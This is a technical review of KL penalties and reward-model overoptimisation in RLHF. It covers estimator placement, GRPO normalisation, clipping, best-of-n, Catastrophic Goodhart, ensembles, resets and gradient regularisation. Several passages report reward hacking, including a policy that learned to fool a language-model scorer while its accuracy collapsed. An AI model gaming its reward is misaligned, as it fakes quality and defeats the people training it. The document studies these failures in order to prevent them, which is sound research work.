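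They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. With K1 in the loss, the model had the highest KL at any given reward, whatever the β. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL at β = 0.001. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two versions of the KL to be nearly equal. To test larger distances, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. The correct gradient reduced the KL steadily, while K3 barely reduced it. The choice therefore matters most when the policy drifts far from the reference, which is also when the penalty is most needed.

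### What token-level losses leave out

A language model generates tokens in sequence, so an early token affects the KL of later ones. Suppose the policy opens a summary with "Honestly" as often as the reference does, but the text it writes after that opening diverges from the reference by 5 nats. The policy could reduce its KL by opening with "Honestly" less often. A loss that penalises each token only for its own divergence does not push the policy to do this, because the first token has not diverged.

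The correct KL gradient multiplies each token's ∇ln π by the sum of log ratios from that token to the end of the response. Token-level losses keep only the token's own log ratio, even when they use an unbiased formula for it. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos found that including the later tokens' log ratios reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, accept the mathematics but recommend token-level penalties for long reasoning, because a sum over thousands of later tokens is noisy and the penalty has less to prevent when rewards are reliable. Their evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, a method that penalizes whole responses, averaged 10.6% accuracy over seven datasets, while GRPO with a token-level penalty averaged 31.2%. But WARP also merges the weights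 of several models, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. The argument also depends on reliable rewards, which RLHF often lacks.

### What happened when researchers compared the placements

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems with K1 or K3 in the reward or the loss. They used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and sampled fresh responses from the current policy for every update. The table shows their results next to the gradient that each placement gives in the two-token example.

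| Placement | Gradient in the example (true value 0.222) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several β values |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |

The negative gradient for K3 in the reward means the penalty pushes this policy away from the reference. In general, K3 in the reward gives the gradient of the intended KL minus the gradient of the KL with its arguments swapped. The two cancel close to the reference, so the penalty is nearly absent there, and a larger β mostly amplifies the error that remains farther from it. This fits the collapse that Shah and colleagues observed in both models.

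With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, although a figure caption lists it as unstable at β = 0.1 while the text lists it as stable. Where Qwen's training was stable, it performed about as well as with no penalty, which is expected because the penalty's gradient averages zero. The noise grows with β, so raising β in response to a drifting policy would make this bug worse.

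K3 in the loss trained stably despite its bias, because at each token it still pulls the policy towards the reference, but it produced worse models than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave Qwen average relative improvements over K3 in the loss of 6.21% on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's relative improvement was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%).

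A further experiment supports the gradient explanation. Adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the full gradient, so either formula gives the correct result. In the two-token example, K3's −0.078 and 0.300 add up to 0.222. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way at β = 0.1, and every version with a correct gradient outperformed the version that added K3 only to the loss.

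However, all these comparisons hold β fixed, and at the same β, K1 in the reward restrains the policy by a different amount than K3 in the loss. Larger values of β lowered the scores throughout, and in a separate test on code reasoning the run without any penalty did best. Part of the advantage of K1 in the reward could therefore come from how strongly it restrains the policy. Plotting scores against realised KL would show whether it does. Shah and colleagues did measure KL(π_ref‖π), which was lower for K3 in the loss, and the policy's entropy, which was lower for K1 in the reward. They concluded that neither explained the gap.

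Large systems often generate responses with a copy of the policy that is several updates old, to avoid leaving hardware idle. None of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient on these responses. In tests with responses from up to 20 updates earlier, training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but became unstable with either of the other placements or with no penalty.

### Why GRPO needs a different placement

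The advice to put K1 in the reward fails for standard GRPO. Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and all three runs collapsed when they subtracted the KL from the reward before GRPO normalised the rewards within each group. Shah and colleagues did not encounter this problem because their algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

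Dividing by the standard deviation does damage when, for example, all eight answers in a group are correct. Each answer earns 1 − β·K1, so the rewards differ only because of the penalty. Their standard deviation is proportional to β, and dividing by it cancels β. The penalty is then as strong at β = 0.0001 as at β = 1, and it applies at full strength to the questions the model has already mastered. Yao and colleagues explain more generally that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's normalised advantages follow the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This function is not linear in p, so subtracting the KL before normalising changes the objective.

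Their remedy is to normalise the task reward first and then subtract, at each token, β times the sum of log ratios from that token onwards. This also restores the effect on later tokens. The placement avoids the collapse in every case, but the evidence that it produces better models is mixed. They compared it with K3 in the loss by pass@16, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it scored higher on all six mathematics benchmarks, including 63.9% against 51.3% on the 2024 AIME competition. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored lower on AIME, at 41.1% against 46.5%.

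### Noise, rare samples and clipping

An estimate with the right average can still be too noisy to use. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by using the probabilities that the model already computes for every token in the vocabulary. At each position in the sampled response, the code calculates the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, then adds up these values. In the two-token example, this gives 0.193 every time. For longer responses, the sum varies only with which response the policy samples. Amini et al. prove that the sum has the same average as K1 and never has a higher variance.

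To measure the difference, they fine-tuned GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The table gives each KL estimate in nats per response, with its standard deviation.

| Estimate | From 1 sample | From 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact sum at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| K3 on the whole response | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

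K3, which many practitioners prefer for its low variance, was about 16 times as variable as K1. Its ratio π_ref/π becomes very large when the fine-tuned model writes a negative review that the original model would often have written. K3's average should still be 6.76, and Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. K3 was more accurate than K1 on Tang and Munos's artificial problems, where the two distributions were only about half a nat apart. It works well for single tokens and small drifts but poorly for whole responses that have drifted far.

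The lower noise also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with gradients from the exact sum and 18 with ordinary sampled gradients, at β values from 0.01 to 0.1. They selected the models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL. The exact sum produced 76% of these models and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. It also gave more consistent rewards and KL values over five repeated runs.

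The exact sum takes little extra computation but a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 4 bytes per probability, a 1,000-token response needs 0.6 gigabytes for each of the two models. Zhang and Ba reduce this by computing the KL exactly over the policy's most probable tokens, 32 in their main experiments, and estimating the rest from one sampled token. The obvious way of combining the two parts gave a correct value but again an incorrect gradient, because it also shifted probability away from the top tokens. They derived a correction, but accuracy on the search task was higher without it, at 42.5% against 36.4%, probably because the error kept the policy's outputs more varied. Using the swapped KL in the same scheme gave 42.3%. An unbiased gradient makes the code optimise the stated objective, but another objective may still work better.

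K3's exponential also causes trouble in diffusion language models. These models refine a whole response at once, so *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) had to apply the formulas to whole responses. If the policy gives a response a log-probability 20 nats below the reference's, K2 is 200 and K3 is about 485 million. In the paper's experiments, a model trained on Sudoku improved steadily with K2, stagnated with K3 and collapsed with K1. All three estimators were used in the loss, where only K2 has the correct gradient.

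Libraries often clip large values to avoid such numbers. Late-2025 releases of verl, for example, limited each token's log ratio to between −20 and 20 and its K3 estimate to at most 10. Clipping keeps training numerically stable, but the derivative of a clipped value is zero. K3 reaches 10 when the reference model assigns the sampled token about 13.6 times the probability that the policy does, so the penalty provides no gradient on the tokens that the policy has suppressed most.

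In the two-token example, suppose the policy has moved to 0.97 and 0.03 while the reference is still at 0.5 each. K3 for the second token is then 12.9, which the code clips to 10. Clipping lowers the average estimate only from 0.56 to 0.47, which is hard to notice in a log, but it lowers the average gradient from 0.470 to 0.014, removing 97% of the pull towards the reference. Clipping K1 in the reward does less harm. If the policy has made a token far more probable than the reference does, that token still receives the maximum penalty, though the penalty doesn't grow with further drift. Teams that clip should log the share of tokens affected.

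### Checking the measurement and the gradient

The easiest check is to compute the log ratios before the first update. The policy is still a copy of the reference at that point, so every log ratio should be zero up to rounding. A clearly nonzero value means that the code computes the two sets of probabilities differently, for example with dropout active in one model, or that it has loaded the wrong checkpoint.

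It helps to log both K1 and K3 during training, per token and without clipping. They should agree within sampling noise while the drift is small. If K1 stays negative over large batches, the samples probably don't come from the policy whose probabilities the code is using. In the two-token example, sampling from the reference by mistake would give a K1 of −0.22 and a K3 of 0.34, against a true KL of 0.19. Stale responses, small probability differences between generation and training software, and sampling that excludes unlikely tokens can all cause milder versions of this disagreement. If K3 jumps while K1 stays steady, a few rare tokens are probably responsible.

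Every few hundred updates, the team can compute the exact token-level sum on a small batch, perhaps 16 responses, and compare it with K1 on the same responses. The two will differ by chance on each response, but their averages should agree within the noise. If they differ by a constant ratio, the usual cause is a difference in units, such as bits instead of nats or a mean instead of a sum.

These comparisons don't test the gradient, so the team can also start a short run with a β perhaps 100 times the usual value and confirm that the policy stays near the reference while the reward hardly changes. An implementation with k1 in the loss fails this test because a larger β only adds more noise. The team can then start from a policy that has already drifted, set the reward to zero and check that the KL falls.

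K3 in the loss passes both tests because it also pulls the policy back to the reference, but a unit test based on the two-token example can detect it. The test feeds the training code logits that give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, averages the KL gradient over many samples and compares the result with 0.222. A value of 0.300 means the code is minimising the swapped KL. This may be reasonable when a program checks the answers, but a β tuned for the intended KL no longer applies.

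## How far can a policy be optimised before quality falls?

Once a team can measure and limit the KL, it has to decide how much to allow. The policy misses improvements if the limit is too low, but it overoptimises and quality falls if the limit is too high. Finding the point where quality starts to fall would take a great many human comparisons at every stage of a run, so researchers have mostly studied it with a second reward model in place of human raters.

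### An experiment with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the experiment that later work has copied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used either PPO or best-of-n to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already trained with SFT, against each proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

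The proxy score kept climbing as the KL grew. The gold reward climbed with it at first, then levelled off and fell. With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer predicted preferences barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

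A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. This comparison covers only two sizes. The Pythia models of Çağatan and Akgün don't fit the pattern, because they tolerated very different amounts of KL.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 samples was "A sponge". The best of 100 described a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The curves are therefore smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model is also a reward model that scores some answers oddly, and the experiment cannot detect errors that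 the gold model shares with its human labelers.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the gold reward for each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL:

Best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·ln d)

R is the average gold reward relative to the SFT policy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at the start, and b how fast the improvement wears off.

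If a reward model's scores follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, raising the average score by d standard deviations takes a KL of at least d²/2 nats. A gain of one standard deviation takes at least 0.5 nats, two take 2 and three take 4.5, which is why reward grows with the square root of the KL.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d.

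Suppose, with invented values, that a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 in a reinforcement learning run. Gold reward peaks at d = e^1.5 = 4.48, which is a KL of 20 nats, where it reaches 0.90 standard deviations. If training continues, the policy falls back to the SFT model's quality by 148 nats. A slightly better reward model allows much more optimisation before quality falls, because the KL at the peak depends exponentially on a/b. Lowering b to 0.16 moves the peak from 20 nats to 70 and raises the gold reward there to 1.34.

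The formulas also give the cost of missing the peak, and this cost doesn't depend on a or b.

| KL relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 75% | 85% |
| half | 91% | 95% |
| double | 83% | 92% |
| four times | 0% | 61% |

A KL budget that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction loses little quality, and stopping early loses less than stopping late. The reinforcement learning entries for small KL are less reliable, because the formula used for them has an infinite slope at zero and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there.

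Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each curve and extrapolating.

Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never declines. With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, for example, 80% of any gain in proxy score is a gain in gold reward, however far the optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model may learn, for example, to score longer answers higher, and continue to do so after extra length has stopped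 helping.

### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n changes no weights, but choosing among samples still produces a new distribution over responses, and this distribution has a KL from the reference:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL formula for best-of-n sampling by replacing each response with its rank u among the reference policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the reference policy, u is uniform. The best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), so the KL is the average of ln n + (n − 1)·ln u over that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

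For n = 16, the formula gives ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 samples scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and no policy with the same KL could gain more than 1.92. Best-of-n therefore comes close to the highest average reward possible for a given KL.

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is, in general, only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound. The true KL can be well below this bound when a prompt has few plausible answers. If the reference policy writes one of two answers with equal probability, the best of 16 samples is almost always the better answer, and the true KL is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The bound on the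 swapped KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is n − 1 − ln n, or 12.2 nats at n = 16, so confusing the two directions in a log would badly misstate how far best-of-n has moved from the reference.

### Equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. The KL of best-of-n grows with ln n, while Gao and colleagues found that the KL of PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Part of this KL comes from changes that don't affect either score, such as a change in the policy's most common opening phrase or its punctuation.

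A KL budget found with best-of-n therefore doesn't apply to PPO. Reaching the 20 nats in the example above with best-of-n would take more than a billion samples per prompt. The two methods look much more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy score. On that plot, PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold than best-of-n but reaches a higher peak gold reward.

The KL penalty did less in these experiments than practitioners usually assume. Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without one. When they varied the penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, a larger β made the run settle at a smaller KL, with the same gold reward as an unpenalised run at that KL. The penalty therefore affected the gold reward in the same way as early stopping. At equal KL it raised the proxy score, which widened the gap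 between the proxy and gold rewards without improving quality.

*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, states that a higher KL penalty, β, reduces overoptimisation at a given KL. The chapter cites no experiment for this, and measurements by Gao and colleagues contradict it, although Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. If their result holds, raising β only selects a point on the curve of quality against KL, and improving the curve requires a better reward model or a different kind of restraint.

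### How the budget grows with preference data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

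Their model starts from a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. No policy can then gain more than

s·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K follows from how much K is needed to shift a normal distribution. The limit from M follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of 2pM normal draws is about √(2·ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy whose gain comes within a constant factor of the limit.

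Suppose p is 1% and a team has 100,000 comparisons. The data can support a KL budget of about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise the budget to 9.9 nats and the maximum gain by 14%, to 4.5 standard deviations. As a practical rule, the KL budget should grow with log M, so ten times the data justifies about 2.3 more nats and twice the data about 0.7.

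To test the predicted gain, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward it could reach on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. With noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. When they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them, the curve explained 95% to 96%.

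These fits rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which fitted much worse, but they are weaker evidence for the exact form. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about as well as one in √log M, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the results show the value of covering more prompts but not whether more comparisons per prompt would have the same effect.

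The rule for the KL budget rests on the theory, because the fits cover the height of the peak and not the KL at which it occurs. The theory also explains why quality stops rising better than it explains why quality falls. Its ideal proxy gives every unfamiliar response an average score, so extra KL neither helps nor harms, whereas real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar responses very high scores. The experiments used no human labels, and the researchers trained no policies. They used best-of-n and an exact reweighting of the samples, which waste little KL. A PPO run needs a larger KL budget for the same gain, and nobody has measured whether that budget also grows with log M.

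### Finding the budget for a particular run

Since p, a and b are unknown in practice, a team has to measure to find the peak. If β only sets where on the curve a run stops, the team can replace a sweep over β with one run that has a weak penalty, saving checkpoints at KL values that roughly double, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats. The curve is flat near its top, so this spacing is close enough to find a checkpoint near the peak.

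Fresh human comparisons are the best measure of each checkpoint's quality. A second reward model trained on separate data is a cheaper measure. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer raised the other's. The method misses errors that both halves share. If labelers overrate confident answers, both reward models will too, and their scores will rise together while quality falls.

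A team needs to repeat the measurement if it changes the reward model or the algorithm, or if it collects new labels from the current policy and retrains the reward model. Retraining on these labels lets the policy be optimised further before quality falls, because the reward model has now been trained on responses that the policy produces. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance d over k such rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold reward. In the example with a peak at 20 nats, four rounds would raise the gain from 0.90 to 2.14. That is probably too optimistic, because the estimate relies on the formula's steep slope at small distances, where Gao and colleagues distrust it, and assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first.

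### When a small KL gives no protection

A small KL does not guarantee that optimisation is safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. If these errors make the reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If true quality has light tails, that policy can be almost no better than the reference.

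Suppose the reference policy writes a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³, so one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average reward by about 15 points at a KL of only 0.15 nats. A policy that writes responses scoring above 10,000 0.1% of the time gains the same 15 points at 0.02 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 112 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, at least 99% of the responses are unchanged, and almost all of the average reward comes from a few enormous errors.

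Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. An ordinary training run is very unlikely to sample a one-in-a-billion response. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a Pythia 1.4B-based model and Starling 7B-alpha, by scoring random token sequences and, for Starling, responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing that a policy could exploit at low KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02 points.

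Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. In that case, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. Yet Gao and colleagues observed declining quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models depend on quality. Responses that the reward model overrates tend to be worse than average, so optimising for the error lowers quality even when the tails are light.

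Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy-tailed case, but it also changes the effective β. A team can also check for the problem with little effort by logging the largest rewards in each batch alongside the mean and reading those responses. If the top 1% of responses account for most of a gain in mean reward, a low average KL is not good evidence that quality has held up.

### Ensembles, reference resets and gradient regularisation

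Other safeguards are meant to make the reward harder to exploit, or to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. One is an ensemble of several reward models trained with different random seeds or on different data. The policy's reward is the lowest of their scores, or their mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If five models score a strange response 4, 1, 1, 0 and 1, training on the first model alone would push the policy towards that response, but under the lowest-score rule its reward is 0.

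Ensembles do not correct errors that their members share, and models trained on the same comparisons share many. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose subtitle states its conclusion: "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy at intervals during training, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resets on Reddit summarisation, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. Resets raised GRPO's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a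 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no benefit, with a win rate of 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

When Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalties on the smaller Pythia model, none matched the resets at any KL. In theory, resets should add nothing, because if each round reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is the same as the optimum of a single round with the penalty β/i. The result suggests that changing how training proceeds can shift the curve of quality against KL.

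The proposed explanation is based on sharpness, meaning how much the reward changes when the policy's weights change slightly. A small change to a response should rarely change its quality much. If a tiny change in the weights would change the reward a lot, the policy has probably reached a narrow spike in the reward model's scores, which is likely to be an error. In the runs with resets, the gradient shrank late in each round, after the reward had levelled off. At the same time, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

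Gradient regularisation steers training away from spikes in the reward by subtracting from the objective a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Ackermann and colleagues approximate this term by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights. In their mathematics runs, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

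On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached a win rate of 59.2% with gradient regularisation and no KL penalty, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% without any restraint. Smaller models gained only one or two points over the KL penalty. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect its biases.

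Neither technique has evidence from models above 3 billion parameters, and the theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions rather than discrete tokens. The regulariser steers the policy away from sharp peaks in reward, so it can't help where the reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region, such as when every long answer scores too high. A team using resets should also log the KL from the original SFT model, as with Zhou's moving reference.

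### Training without a KL penalty

If the KL penalty only acts like early stopping, a team could drop it and stop early. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) reported an early result in favour of this in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here 0.2% of the total. After 100 steps, the win rate against an older OpenAI model was 48.2% without a penalty, 46.7% with the standard one, and 47.5% when negative KL estimates were clamped to zero.

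By step 180, the unpenalised policy had about six times the KL of the penalised one. Across all of Sun and colleagues' runs, win rates were best at a KL of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token response, and dropped at larger KL, so they recommend early stopping. They suspect that LoRA itself restrains the policy, but could not test this because they lacked the hardware to train all the weights without a penalty. Their result supports leaving out the penalty in a short LoRA run, but provides little evidence about a long run that updates every weight.

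The case for dropping the KL penalty is stronger when rewards are verifiable. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo describe dropping it, as in DAPO, so that the policy could move further from its starting point, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. A long chain of reasoning may have to differ greatly from what the starting model usually writes, and the penalty lowers the policy's score for that difference even when a program has confirmed the answer.

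Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on the same task, grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In some runs a rule checked the final answer, and in others a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which was given the correct answer, scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained policies solved.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
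|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty cost the smaller policy 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the language model as the source of reward, the larger policy ended up solving almost nothing without a penalty, because it had learned to fool the scorer. The penalty prevented this collapse. (For the smaller policy, the difference between having a penalty and having none is within the variation between random seeds.)

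Training on a rule-based reward can still lower a policy's accuracy on some questions. On MATH, a benchmark of harder problems, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with no penalty and grouped the test questions by how well the model did on each category before training. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% in the easiest categories and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% in the hardest. With gradient regularisation, accuracy in the hardest categories rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The changes are small, but averaging over all questions would hide them.

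Leaving out the KL penalty is reasonable when a program checks everything the team wants, or when the run is short and the team evaluates checkpoints during it. It is risky with a learned reward and a fixed number of steps, because nothing stops training when quality peaks. Either way, the team should keep a copy of the starting model and measure the KL divergence between it and saved checkpoints.

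## What does a reward model's test accuracy leave out?

The reward model limits how much a policy can usefully be optimised, so teams test it before training against it. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy. The team sets aside some of its labelled comparisons, scores both responses in each pair, and counts how often the response that labellers chose scores higher. Random scores would give 50% accuracy. Public benchmarks do the same with curated pairs. The best known, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

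Test accuracy is easy to measure because it doesn't involve a policy, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how well the reward model judges the responses a policy learns to produce. The test pairs are mostly ordinary responses, while optimisation favours whichever responses score highest. Accuracy also depends only on which response in a pair scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

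### A rare error that accuracy barely registers

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are bad but the reward model scores them above all the others, perhaps because they contain a phrase it overrates. Suppose also that it ranks every other pair correctly. A random pair contains exactly one bad response with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, so accuracy falls from 100% to about 98%. If the reward model were right only 75% of the time elsewhere, the error would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points, because the model would have misranked some of the affected pairs anyway. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the team would probably not notice the drop.

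Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad response returned | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| KL (nats) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

Reinforcement learning can shift a policy until it writes only the bad responses. If these made up 1% of the original model's output and keep their relative proportions, the policy's KL from the original model is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. That is within the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their story-writing model.

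*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for simplified policies, wrong rewards on improbable responses barely affect policy-gradient training. This seems to contradict the example above, but the proof covers a fixed training time, and the maximum probability it allows for those responses shrinks exponentially as that time grows. One response in a hundred is not rare enough for the result to apply. A run that samples 256 responses per update will see, on average, two or three bad ones each time.

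### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models at two sizes, either on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, or on a larger mix that added human and web data. They tested each one on RewardBench, then used it for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
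|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The SFT model averaged 56.8, so all four reward models helped. The extra data raised the smaller reward model's benchmark score by almost 19 points, but the PPO-trained policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A drop of 0.6 could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the higher benchmark score did not visibly improve the policy. The PPO runs used only UltraFeedback prompts, which might not have drawn on what the broader reward model had learned. But when Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts, the policy's average fell further, to 60.9.

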